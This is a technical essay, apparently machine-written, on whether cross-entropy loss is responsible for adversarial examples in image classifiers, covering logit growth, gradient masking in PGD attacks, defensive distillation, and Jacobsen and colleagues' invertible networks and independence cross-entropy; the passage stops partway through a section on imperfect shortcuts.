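# Is Cross-Entropy Loss to Blame for Adversarial Examples?

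## Cross-entropy, adversarial examples and what blaming the loss would mean

A neural-network classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and picks one class from a fixed list. An algorithm called gradient descent trains the network by adjusting its parameters in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a collection of labelled examples. For classification, that loss is nearly always cross-entropy. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that the network gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two photographs that look identical to the human eye, one that a network correctly classifies as a panda and one that it misclassifies. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in 2013, and researchers still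 disagree about its cause.

Since 2018, several groups have partly blamed cross-entropy. Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, argued that the loss leaves the network's decision boundary too close to the data. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, called cross-entropy "a major reason" for a different failure, in which networks ignore meaningful changes to the input.

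If cross-entropy is to blame, the remedy could be simple, because a loss is easy to swap. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, found little evidence or theory to justify the near-universal use of cross-entropy. They trained 28 combinations of network and dataset with the square loss, which penalises the squared distance between the network's output and a fixed target. The square loss matched or beat cross-entropy's accuracy in 22 of them. Cross-entropy kept a slight edge on images, the focus of most work on adversarial examples. Still, the square loss is a real alternative, so it makes sense to ask what disadvantages cross-entropy has.

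### From logits to loss

The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, and the network's answer is the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$:

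$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Take a network with three classes and a photograph of a cat, for which it outputs the logits 3, 1 and 0.

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Gradient of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat (correct) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | −0.156 |
| dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| truck | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | 0.042 |

The loss is $-\log 0.844$, or about 0.17. Had the photograph shown a dog, the same logits would have cost $-\log 0.114$, about 2.17.

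The last column follows from differentiating the second form of the loss. The term $-z_y$ contributes −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to $z_k$ is $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_k$. So

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y],$$

the predicted probabilities minus the "one-hot" label, a list with 1 at the correct class and 0 everywhere else. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. The entries sum to zero, and the push on the correct logit has size $1 - p_y$. As the network grows confident the push fades, but on paper it never stops.

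### Why the logits keep growing

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, write the loss in a form that makes this plain. Let $m$ be the logit gap, meaning the correct logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the others (with two classes, simply the difference between the two logits). Then

$$L = \log(1 + e^{-m}),$$

which is positive for every finite $m$. In the cat example $m$ is about 1.69. If the network doubles all its logits to 6, 2 and 0, its answer stays the same and the loss drops from 0.17 to 0.02. At 30, 10 and 0 the loss is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Once a network ranks the correct class first on every training example, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its logits, without changing a single answer.

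*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves this for linear classifiers. It considers two-class data that some weight vector $w_*$ separates perfectly, which means $w_*^\top x_n > 0$ for every example once each input $x_n$ has been multiplied by its label, $\pm 1$. The gradient of the loss is a sum of the $x_n$ with negative coefficients, so its dot product with $w_*$ is negative, and the gradient cannot be zero at any finite weights. But gradient descent with a small enough step does drive the gradient to zero, so the weights must grow without bound, and so must every example's logit gap. The weights grow slowly, like the logarithm of the number of steps, while the loss falls in inverse proportion to that number. The square loss instead has a finite target and penalizes overshooting it as much as falling short.

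Deep networks show the same tendency, at least in small experiments. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on tasks such as addition modulo 113. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the updates aligned strongly with a direction that only scales the logits. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the parameters a little at every step, can halt this growth. In arithmetic experiments by Barron and colleagues, the logit gap levelled off near 18 with weight decay and a common setting of the Adam optimiser, but kept growing without weight decay. So the size of the logits in practice depends on the whole training setup, including the loss.

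### Two kinds of adversarial example

Jacobsen and colleagues define adversarial examples by comparing the classifier with an "oracle", in practice a human judge. Write $D(x)$ for the classifier's answer on input $x$ and $o(x)$ for the oracle's. Someone changes $x$ into $x^*$. The result is a perturbation-based adversarial example if the classifier's answer changes, to a wrong one, although the true class does not:

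$$D(x^*) \neq D(x), \qquad o(x^*) = o(x).$$

It is an invariance-based adversarial example if the true class changes although the classifier's answer does not:

$$D(x^*) = D(x), \qquad o(x^*) \neq o(x).$$

The network is too sensitive to something irrelevant in the perturbation-based case, and not sensitive enough to something that matters in the invariance-based case. The same image can be either, depending on which image the attacker started from. Suppose people see a dog in $x^*$ but the network classifies it as a cat. Then $x^*$ is perturbation-based if the attacker started from a dog photograph that the network had classified correctly, and invariance-based if the attacker started from a cat photograph.

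The perturbation-based definition is very broad without a limit on the size of the change, so researchers nearly always add one. The most common limit, called $\ell_\infty$, caps the change to each colour value of each pixel. Digital images store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 means that no value may move by more than 8 steps, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the usual limit for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once. The main alternative, $\ell_2$, caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack of stated size.

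The margin is the distance from the data to the nearest point at which the classifier changes its answer. Nar and colleagues treat adversarial examples as a sign of a poor margin. For small perturbations this is almost true by definition, because if the margin at some image is smaller than the attacker's limit, an adversarial example exists within that limit. The distance must be measured between inputs, since a network can hold two classes far apart in its last layers and still have a tiny margin if its earlier layers magnify small changes to the image. The logit gap is not a margin either, because doubling every logit doubles the gap without moving the boundary.

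### PGD and adversarial training

The standard way to look for perturbation-based examples is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker knows the network's weights, starts at or near the original image, computes how the loss would change with each pixel value, and moves every value a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. If the result breaks the size limit, the attacker pulls it back to the nearest permitted image, and then repeats. In the notation of Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, one step under the $\ell_\infty$ limit is

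$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and Proj is the pulling back. The loss $L$ is usually cross-entropy again. It thus has two separate jobs in this field: the trainer lowers it by changing the weights, and the attacker raises it by changing the input. An attack that succeeds proves that an adversarial example exists. One that fails proves nothing, so a robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper limit on the true figure.

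Adversarial training puts the two jobs together. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, choose the weights $\theta$ to minimise the loss on the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each training input:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y; \theta).$$

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) notes that the inner maximum is generally intractable, so in practice the trainer runs PGD on each batch and trains on the examples it finds. Adversarial training is one of the few defences that later attacks have not defeated.

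Cross-entropy is a surrogate loss both for training a network and for attacking it. The attacker wants a wrong answer and uses a high loss as a proxy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a case where the image with the higher loss is still classified correctly. In a ten-class version, suppose the attacker can reach two images. On the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and each of the rest 0.10, so the answer is correct even though the loss is about 2.2. On the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and a single rival 0.51, which gives a wrong answer with a loss of only about 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first image and reports that the network withstood the attack.

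### How large logits blind an attack

A more common way for attacks to fail is gradient masking, in which a network looks robust only because its gradients mislead or starve the attack. Cross-entropy can produce it by itself, through the formula for its gradient. The chain rule carries that gradient back to the input:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

With two classes this reduces to $(1 - p_y)$ times the gradient of the wrong logit minus the correct one. That gradient gives the attacker the direction towards the boundary. The factor $(1 - p_y)$ only scales its length, and it equals $1/(1 + e^m)$, where $m$ is the logit gap. It is about 0.007 for a gap of 5 and about $10^{-87}$ for a gap of 200, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers most networks use, so the computer stores zero.

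PGD under the $\ell_\infty$ limit uses only the sign of the gradient, so the attacker still takes a full step when the gradient is multiplied by 0.007. But if the gradient is rounded to zero, it has no sign and the attack doesn't move, however close the boundary is. Barron and colleagues show that standard 32-bit software rounds the gradient on the correct logit to zero at a gap of about 16.6, because adding $e^{-m}$ to 1 then gives exactly 1, while the gradients on the other logits stay nonzero up to a gap of about 88. They were studying training, but the arithmetic is the same for an attacker. Between those two gaps, following the computed gradient still raises the wrong logits but no longer lowers the correct one, so PGD moves in a distorted direction.

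Rescaling its logits does not make a network safer. Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant changes no decision, so every adversarial example remains, but the cross-entropy gradient on correctly classified inputs shrinks to zero as the constant grows.

An early defence, defensive distillation, worked by this accident. The network was trained with its logits divided by a "temperature", typically 100, and the division was dropped when the network went into use. To compensate for the division, the network had learned to produce logits about a hundred times larger. In the original evaluation on handwritten digits, attack success fell from 91% at temperature 1 to 0.5% at temperature 100. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*,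 found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one, where the gradient rounded to zero in most cases. They switched to an attack objective based on the logits and succeeded every time. Logit scale did not account for everything, because one older attack kept failing even after they divided the logits by the temperature again, and they could not explain why.

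The clearest demonstration comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, with a perturbation limit of 0.031, against a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained for robustness. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack had almost no effect. When they divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which doesn't change the network's predictions, the same attack gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

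In their full tables, the network classified 81.3% of unaltered test images correctly. PGD on cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 78.9%, whatever step size they tried. PGD on the difference between the best wrong logit and the correct one lowered it to between 40% and 42%, and AutoAttack, their battery of four attacks, lowered it to 40.2%. Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.2%, but the inflated cross-entropy figure could mislead later testers. The gap for this network is extreme. Across all the $\ell_\infty$ defences in the comparison, average robust accuracy under the best ordinary version of PGD was 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the logit difference.

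The attacker can fix this fault and still use cross-entropy as the loss. Yu and colleagues divide the logits by the gap between the two largest before applying softmax, and treat the divisor as a constant when they compute the gradient. They report stronger attacks than with plain cross-entropy or the logit difference.

Large logits are only one cause of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker, often because of random or non-differentiable steps. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. They also list warning signs, including a one-step attack that beats a many-step one and an attack with no limit on perturbation size that still fails on some inputs.

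This makes it harder to test whether the loss is to blame. Changing the training loss changes the scale of the logits, which changes the strength of a cross-entropy attack. Researchers who train one network with cross-entropy and another with a different loss, then run the same PGD attack on both, may be measuring differences in the attack's strength rather than in the networks' robustness. The error can favour either network, since large logits made the distilled network look safe. A fair comparison needs attacks that do not depend on logit scale, preferably adaptive ones designed for each network.

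### Four meanings of "responsible"

To say that cross-entropy is responsible for adversarial examples can mean at least four things, and they need very different evidence.

The boldest claim is that networks trained without cross-entropy are not vulnerable to adversarial examples. Because this covers every other loss, one counterexample would refute it, such as a network trained with the square loss that is vulnerable to small perturbations.

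A more modest reading is that changing only the loss can remove the vulnerability. One replacement loss would be enough to show this, provided that robust accuracy under adaptive attack came close to ordinary accuracy with the same network, data and optimiser. This reading is hard to rule out entirely, because each failure counts against only the loss that was tested. The objective that Jacobsen and colleagues propose needs an invertible network, one whose input can be recovered exactly from its output, so a success with it could not be credited to the loss alone.

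Alternatively, the loss may add a measurable amount to a vulnerability that also has other causes. Finding out how much requires controlled comparisons, which measure the robust accuracy or margin a network gains when researchers replace cross-entropy and change nothing else. Nar and colleagues show why such control matters in their criticism of an older theory. Goodfellow and colleagues had observed that neural networks were vulnerable while one type of support vector machine, an earlier kind of classifier, was not, and concluded that the networks were not nonlinear enough. But the two kinds of classifier differ in many other ways, including how people train them, so the contrast alone could not establish the cause. The same objection applies to anyone who changes the loss along with the architecture or the learning rate and credits the loss with the result.

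In the weakest sense, blaming cross-entropy means saying that it permits the vulnerability, which is almost certainly true. The ordinary training loss depends only on the logits at the training inputs. Two networks that agree on all of those have the same loss, even if a tiny change to an image changes one network's answer and not the other's. But the square loss permits this too, as does any loss that depends only on the outputs at the training points. Adversarial training is the exception, because its loss also depends on the outputs near each training point. Jacobsen and colleagues make a similar criticism, though about invariance-based examples, when they write that cross-entropy gives "no incentive to explain all class-dependent aspects of the input". This is a serious criticism of cross-entropy in particular only if some other loss permits less.

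Evidence for another cause can refute the stronger claims against cross-entropy, but it doesn't by itself show that the loss plays no part. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show in synthetic settings that a network becomes vulnerable when it packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has dimensions, so that changing one disturbs others. They present this as a complement to explanations based on the data or the architecture. The choice of loss could still make such packing better or worse, and only the controlled comparison would show whether it does.

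## The argument that cross-entropy lets a network ignore much of what defines a class

A class usually has several identifying features. A goose has a long neck and a characteristic outline and plumage, and it often stands near water. A network that can identify every goose in its training set by plumage gains little from also learning the neck, and an attacker could then replace most of the bird without changing the network's answer. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training produces networks like this. Their evidence comes from an unusual network that let them inspect the information that doesn't affect its answers.

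### A network with an inverse

The layers of an ordinary network discard information, so it is hard to work out which images the network treats alike. Jacobsen and colleagues used a "fully invertible RevNet", in which every layer has an exact inverse. Such a layer typically splits its input into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and outputs

$$a' = a, \qquad b' = b + g(a).$$

Subtracting $g(a')$ from $b'$ recovers $b$. The function $g$ doesn't have to be invertible, so it can be a small convolutional network. The halves swap roles from layer to layer.

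Earlier invertible classifiers still ended in an ordinary linear step that boiled thousands of features down to one logit per class. The fully invertible version drops that step. It turns an image with $d$ pixel values into $d$ output numbers and uses one of them per class as the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues call the logits the semantic variables, $z_s$, and all the other outputs the nuisance variables, $z_n$:

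$$F(x) = (z_s, z_n).$$

For a digit image of 28 × 28 pixels and ten classes, this gives 10 logits and 774 nuisance variables. Only the logits enter the softmax, so the network's prediction does not depend on $z_n$. Running the network backwards with $z_s$ fixed and different values of $z_n$ produces images that all have the same logits.

Metameric sampling uses this to combine two images. The name comes from research on perception, where metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to an observer. Take the logits $z_s$ of one image and the nuisance variables $\tilde z_n$ of another, and invert:

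$$x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n).$$

Suppose the logits come from an image of a 3 and the nuisance variables from an image of a 7. If the logits held everything that defines a 3, the resulting image should be a 3, perhaps with the slant and stroke width of the 7.

### Same logits, different object

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the result was instead a 7. The metamers looked like the image that had supplied the nuisance variables, but the network gave them exactly the same logits as the other image. The same happened on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the method worked for almost any pair of images.

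Jacobsen and colleagues also trained a network on a synthetic task, telling apart points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. In a flat slice through two random data points, the learned boundary looked correct. In a slice through a point and one of its metamers, the region assigned to one sphere extended to the other. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain this, since researchers can sample unlimited points from a sphere.

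Ordinary networks can't be run in reverse, so for ResNet-152, a standard ImageNet classifier with 152 layers, they used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of one photograph until its logits approximately matched those of a photograph from another class. The adjusted photograph still looked like the original, so the effect also occurs in networks that aren't invertible.

This attack is very close to an ordinary perturbation attack, though. If it starts from a photograph of a dog and matches the logits of a goose, the result is an invariance-based example relative to the goose and a perturbation-based one relative to the dog. The metamers from the invertible network are also both kinds of example, to the extent that they resemble the image that supplied the nuisance variables. We therefore cannot tell from the pictures alone whether the network ignores what makes a dog a dog or overreacts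 to a faint goose-like pattern.

On MNIST, Jacobsen and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on a cross-entropy network's nuisance variables, which have no effect on the network's answer. This classifier predicted the digit even better than the logits did, so the network was ignoring variables that contained nearly everything needed to identify the class.

The method may also be numerically unreliable. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, showed that common invertible architectures can stop being invertible in practice because the inverse magnifies small errors. This can happen with inputs unlike the training data, and a metamer may be such an input because it combines outputs that may never have occurred together. Researchers can check a metamer by running it forwards through the network and comparing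 the logits. The ResNet-152 result does not depend on an inverse.

Nor does the method of Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, which works on ordinary convolutional networks and transformers. Their algorithm moves from a source image towards a target image of another class, but strips out of each step the part that would change the network's confidence. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and $\Delta$ is the difference between the target and the current image, the step is proportional to

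$$\Delta - \frac{g \cdot \Delta}{\|g\|^2}\, g.$$

Because each step has a finite length, it drifts slightly, and a small correction then raises the confidence again. Starting from an image of a goose and moving toward one of a Scottish terrier, they reached an image that people see as a terrier but that a ResNet-50 still classified as a goose with very high confidence. They got similar results for every pairing of five images, each from a different ImageNet class. The network also stayed confident along the whole straight line from the source to the final image, but its confidence collapsed when they went slightly further along that line.

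A full-size ImageNet input has 150,528 pixel values, and holding the confidence fixed rules out only one direction of movement at each point, so it is less surprising that the path gets so close to the target. The classification is still wrong, and adversarially trained networks failed in the same way. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that training against small perturbations can even increase this kind of error.

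### Why the loss has no objection

To explain the failure, Jacobsen and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With $H$ for uncertainty in bits,

$$I(y; z) = H(y) - H(y \mid z).$$

Ten equally common classes have an uncertainty of $\log_2 10$, about 3.3 bits. If the logits settle the class completely, $H(y \mid z_s)$ is zero and $I(y; z_s)$ is 3.3 bits. The average cross-entropy, also in bits, can never fall below $H(y \mid z_s)$, so

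$$I(y; z_s) \ge H(y) - \text{average cross-entropy}.$$

Lowering the loss thus increases the information in the logits. Once the loss is near zero, the logits contain all 3.3 bits and there is almost nothing left to gain.

However, an image can contain the same 3.3 bits several times over. An invertible network loses nothing, so its outputs together have as much information about the class as the image does. The chain rule of mutual information splits this total in two ways:

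$$I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n \mid z_s) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s \mid z_n).$$

The term $I(y; z_n \mid z_s)$ is the information about $y$ that the nuisance variables add once the logits are known. Cross-entropy training drives it towards zero by raising $I(y; z_s)$. But training does not limit $I(y; z_n)$, the information about $y$ that the nuisance variables carry on their own.

Jacobsen and colleagues built a dataset, binary shiftMNIST, that isolates this gap. Every training image is an ordinary digit with one added pixel whose position reveals the class. The pixel is absent at test time. We can compare two hypothetical networks, one whose logits encode only the pixel's position and one whose logits also encode the digit's shape. If we assume that a digit's shape always reveals its class, their logits carry the following information on the training images.

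| Information about the class, in bits | Logits contain the pixel only | Logits contain pixel and shape |
|---|---:|---:|
| $I(y; z_s)$ | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| $I(y; z_n \mid z_s)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $I(y; z_n)$ | 3.3 | 0 |
| $I(y; z_s \mid z_n)$ | 0 | 3.3 |

Both networks can reach a cross-entropy of practically zero, so the loss doesn't favor the one that has learned the shape. Gradient descent may well lead a network to learn the pixel instead, since it is a much simpler feature. When the pixel disappears, that network's logits no longer distinguish the classes, although the digit is still plainly visible.

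The argument is sound, but very little of it is specific to cross-entropy. A network trained with the square loss, or with any other loss that depends only on the logits and the labels, could also do perfectly in training by reading the pixel alone. The argument is really an objection to training a network only to fit labels. One could just as well blame the dataset, since the pixel is an extreme case of a predictive but fragile feature.

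### Independence cross-entropy

The remedy follows from the second way of splitting the information. If training also forces $I(y; z_n)$ down to zero, then $I(y; z_s \mid z_n)$ must equal the total, and the network can no longer leave the digit's shape in its nuisance variables. Jacobsen and colleagues call their new objective independence cross-entropy. It needs an invertible network, because a non-invertible one could satisfy it by discarding the shape.

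The objective keeps ordinary cross-entropy on the logits and adds a second classifier, the nuisance classifier, which tries to predict the class from $z_n$. Write $p_y$ for the probability that the logits give the correct class and $q_y$ for the probability from the nuisance classifier. With $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $\phi$ for those of the nuisance classifier, the core of the objective is

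$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \big[ -\log p_y(z_s) + \log q_y(z_n) \big].$$

The nuisance classifier adjusts $\phi$ to raise $\log q_y$, so it learns to extract as much class information from $z_n$ as it can. The network adjusts $\theta$ to lower the same term, which removes the information the nuisance classifier has found, while the first term keeps the network's own classifications correct. Generative adversarial networks are trained in a similar way, with one network producing images and another learning to distinguish them from real ones.

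The contest depends on a strong nuisance classifier. On average, $H(y) + \log_2 q_y$ is a lower bound on $I(y; z_n)$, and the bound is tight only if the classifier extracts all the class information in $z_n$. If the classifier is weak, the network might learn to leave class information in $z_n$ in a form the classifier can't detect, instead of moving it out.

Partly for this reason, Jacobsen and colleagues add a likelihood term. It asks each nuisance variable to follow a bell curve with a learned mean and width:

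$$-\sum_k \log p_k(z_{n,k}) - \log \left| \det J_F(x) \right|.$$

Here $p_k$ is the density of the $k$-th curve and $J_F(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The determinant measures how much the network stretches or squeezes space around the image. Without it, the network could reach a high density by shrinking all its nuisance variables towards a point. The likelihood term stabilizes training and encourages the logits and the nuisance variables to be independent.

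### What the theorem guarantees

Jacobsen and colleagues' Theorem 6 is meant to show that this objective protects the network when the data change. Let $D$ be the training distribution and $D'$ the shifted one, such as shiftMNIST without its pixel. The theorem supposes that training has succeeded, so that $I_D(y; z_n) = 0$, and makes two assumptions about the shift:

$$I_{D'}(y; z_n) \le I_D(y; z_n), \qquad I_{D'}(y; z_s \mid z_n) \le I_{D'}(y; z_s).$$

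The left inequality means that the nuisance variables do not become more informative after the shift. The right one excludes synergy, which is information about the class that is available only from the logits and the nuisance variables together.

The proof is then short. Since $I_D(y; z_n)$ is zero, $I_{D'}(y; z_n)$ is zero too, and the chain rule under the shifted distribution gives

$$I_{D'}(y; x) = I_{D'}(y; z_s \mid z_n) \le I_{D'}(y; z_s) \le I_{D'}(y; x).$$

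The last step holds because the logits are computed from the image, so they cannot contain more information about the class than the image does. Since the two ends are equal, everything between them is equal too. The logits therefore contain all the class information in the shifted image.

Jacobsen and colleagues added the assumption that excludes synergy in a July 2020 revision, where they thank Ryota Tomioka for finding a mistake in the original proof. The repaired proof is correct, but it doesn't quite match the printed theorem. The theorem equates the information in the logits with that in the *training* images, whereas the proof equates it with that in the *shifted* images. On shiftMNIST this hardly matters, because the digit alone is still enough to identify the class. If a shift also blurred the digits, the two quantities would differ.

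The extra assumption is needed because making the nuisance variables independent of the class is not enough to put the class information in the logits. For example, let two fair coins set $z_s$ and $z_n$ to 0 or 1, and let the class be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ. The nuisance variable $z_n$ is independent of the class, as the objective requires, but so is the logit $z_s$, and the class can only be determined from both together.

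A network could get into this position on data like shiftMNIST. Let $p$ be the class that the pixel indicates and $s$ the class that the digit's shape indicates. Imagine a network that classifies by the pixel alone. Its logits contain only $p$, while its nuisance variables contain the writing style and the difference $s - p$ modulo 10. The network loses no information, because $p$ and the difference together determine $s$. On the training images $p$ and $s$ always agree, so the difference is always 0 and the nuisance classifier cannot use it to predict the class. The likelihood term does not rule out this network either, because the logits and the nuisance variables are already independent on the training images.

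Moving the pixel to a random position in each image makes $p$ and the difference useless on their own, but together they still reveal the digit. The theorem's assumptions exclude this kind of synergy. If the pixel is deleted instead and the network treats its absence as $p = 0$, the difference becomes $s$ itself. The nuisance variables' information about the digit then rises from 0 to 3.3 bits, which the assumptions also exclude. Whether the assumptions hold therefore depends on how the network encodes its inputs, which cannot be determined from the dataset alone. Real networks may never learn anything as contrived as subtraction modulo 10, but the theorem does not rule it out.

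The guarantee also applies to the information in the logits, not to the network's answer. Logits are real numbers, so the pixel could determine which one is largest while tiny differences among the other nine encoded the digit's shape. The logits would then contain all 3.3 bits after the shift, but the network would still answer with the class that the pixel indicates.

### How much the new loss helped

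Although the theorem leaves some questions open, the new loss did change what the network learned on MNIST. Jacobsen and colleagues held a digit's logits fixed and gradually replaced its nuisance variables with those of another digit. This turned the digit into a different one when the network was trained with cross-entropy, but changed only its style when the network was trained with independence cross-entropy. Under the new loss, a classifier trained on the nuisance variables performed poorly, while the network's accuracy on ordinary test digits stayed about the same.

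ShiftMNIST is the harder test. It has a textured version as well as the binary one. In the textured version, each class has its own type of background texture during training, but the textures are paired with digits at random during testing. The table gives the error rates on the shifted test images, where random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

| Network and loss | Binary, % error | Textured, % error |
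|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80 | 87.83 |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09 | 73.71 |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.73 | 59.99 |

Jacobsen and colleagues emphasise the difference in error between the top and bottom rows, which is about 39 points on the binary version and 28 on the textured version. (Their table gives the binary difference as 38.33, but the error rates give 39.07.) Those rows differ in architecture as well as loss. With the invertible network, switching from cross-entropy to the new loss lowers the error by about 22 points on the binary version and 14 on the textured version. With cross-entropy, switching from a ResNet to the invertible network lowers it by about 17 and 14 points, so on the textured version the architecture mattered about as much as the loss.

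A drop of 22 points is still a large effect for a change of objective, and it is good evidence that a network trained with plain cross-entropy ignores information it could use. But the comparison adds the nuisance classifier and the likelihood term at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The remaining error is also very high. An ordinary network gets around 1% of MNIST digits wrong, while the network trained with the new loss misclassified more than a third of the binary test images after a single pixel was removed.

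Jacobsen and colleagues did not test whether independence cross-entropy helps against small perturbations, which are what most people mean by adversarial examples. They showed cross-entropy networks failing on ImageNet, but they tested independence cross-entropy only on images of digits.

### Networks trained without class labels

If cross-entropy on class labels were the main cause of excessive invariance, networks trained in other ways should show less of it. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence on this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They measured a network's activations on a natural image, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. Starting from noise rather than a picture of another class avoids the ambiguity of the ResNet-152 attack.

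People then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. The first experiments covered five standard networks trained on ImageNet and five others pretrained on larger datasets. For all ten, people recognised fewer metamers from later layers, and did little better than chance on those from the latest layers. Many of those images looked like noise, but the networks recognised them as easily as the originals. Networks trained without supervision also produced unrecognisable metamers, so features that are enough to predict a class label, such as a planted pixel, cannot be the whole explanation. Of the changes the researchers made to training, adversarial training helped most, as *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes in its account of the experiments, but none closed the gap between networks and people.

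The failures also differ between networks. Feather and colleagues found that when people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks tended not to recognise them either. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes work on ImageNet in which images were heavily altered without changing one network's answer. These images transferred to other architectures much less well than ordinary adversarial examples do. Networks trained with the same loss therefore seem to ignore different things, which fits a loss that allows excessive invariance better than one that requires it.

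Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the size of the problem. They started from random noise and changed it until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times and estimated in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. The estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class.

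The contrast is somewhat less dramatic than it sounds, because much of the variety in the final images could come from their starting points. Random noise already varies in every direction, and the search stops as soon as the network is confident. More importantly, the search succeeds from almost any starting point. Salvatore and colleagues think this also explains small-perturbation attacks, because if the images that a network classifies as cats nearly fill the space, every photograph of a dog must be close to one of them.

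They found the same pattern in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and has no fixed list of classes. At full resolution, the images that CLIP matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions, and the images it matched to a string of gibberish varied just as much. So the problem does not require fixed class labels, but cross-entropy could still be the cause, because CLIP is also trained with a softmax cross-entropy, over which caption belongs to which image.

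*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) provides theoretical evidence against this argument. It proves that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a network that minimises cross-entropy on almost any classification task recovers the true underlying factors up to a linear transformation. ShiftMNIST must violate those assumptions, since a network can minimise cross-entropy there without learning the digit's shape. Whether cross-entropy lets a network ignore part of a class therefore depends heavily on the data, and the interesting cases are those in which learning more would lower the loss.

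### When the shortcut is imperfect

The added pixel in shiftMNIST is always right. Real shortcuts, such as water behind a waterbird, are right most of the time, so a network that relies on them alone has a higher training loss than one that uses features that are always right. Several researchers have found that cross-entropy still often doesn't push the network towards those features, and here, unlike in shiftMNIST, the particular form of the loss matters.

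One reason is that the gradient shrinks as the network grows confident. If plumage alone brings a goose photograph to a probability of 0.99, the gradient from that photograph is only a hundredth of its maximum, which leaves little to train the network to recognize necks. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this "gradient starvation" and gave an example in which one feature identifies the class with certainty but appears in only some of the class's images. In that example, the network never becomes confident about an image that contains only that feature.

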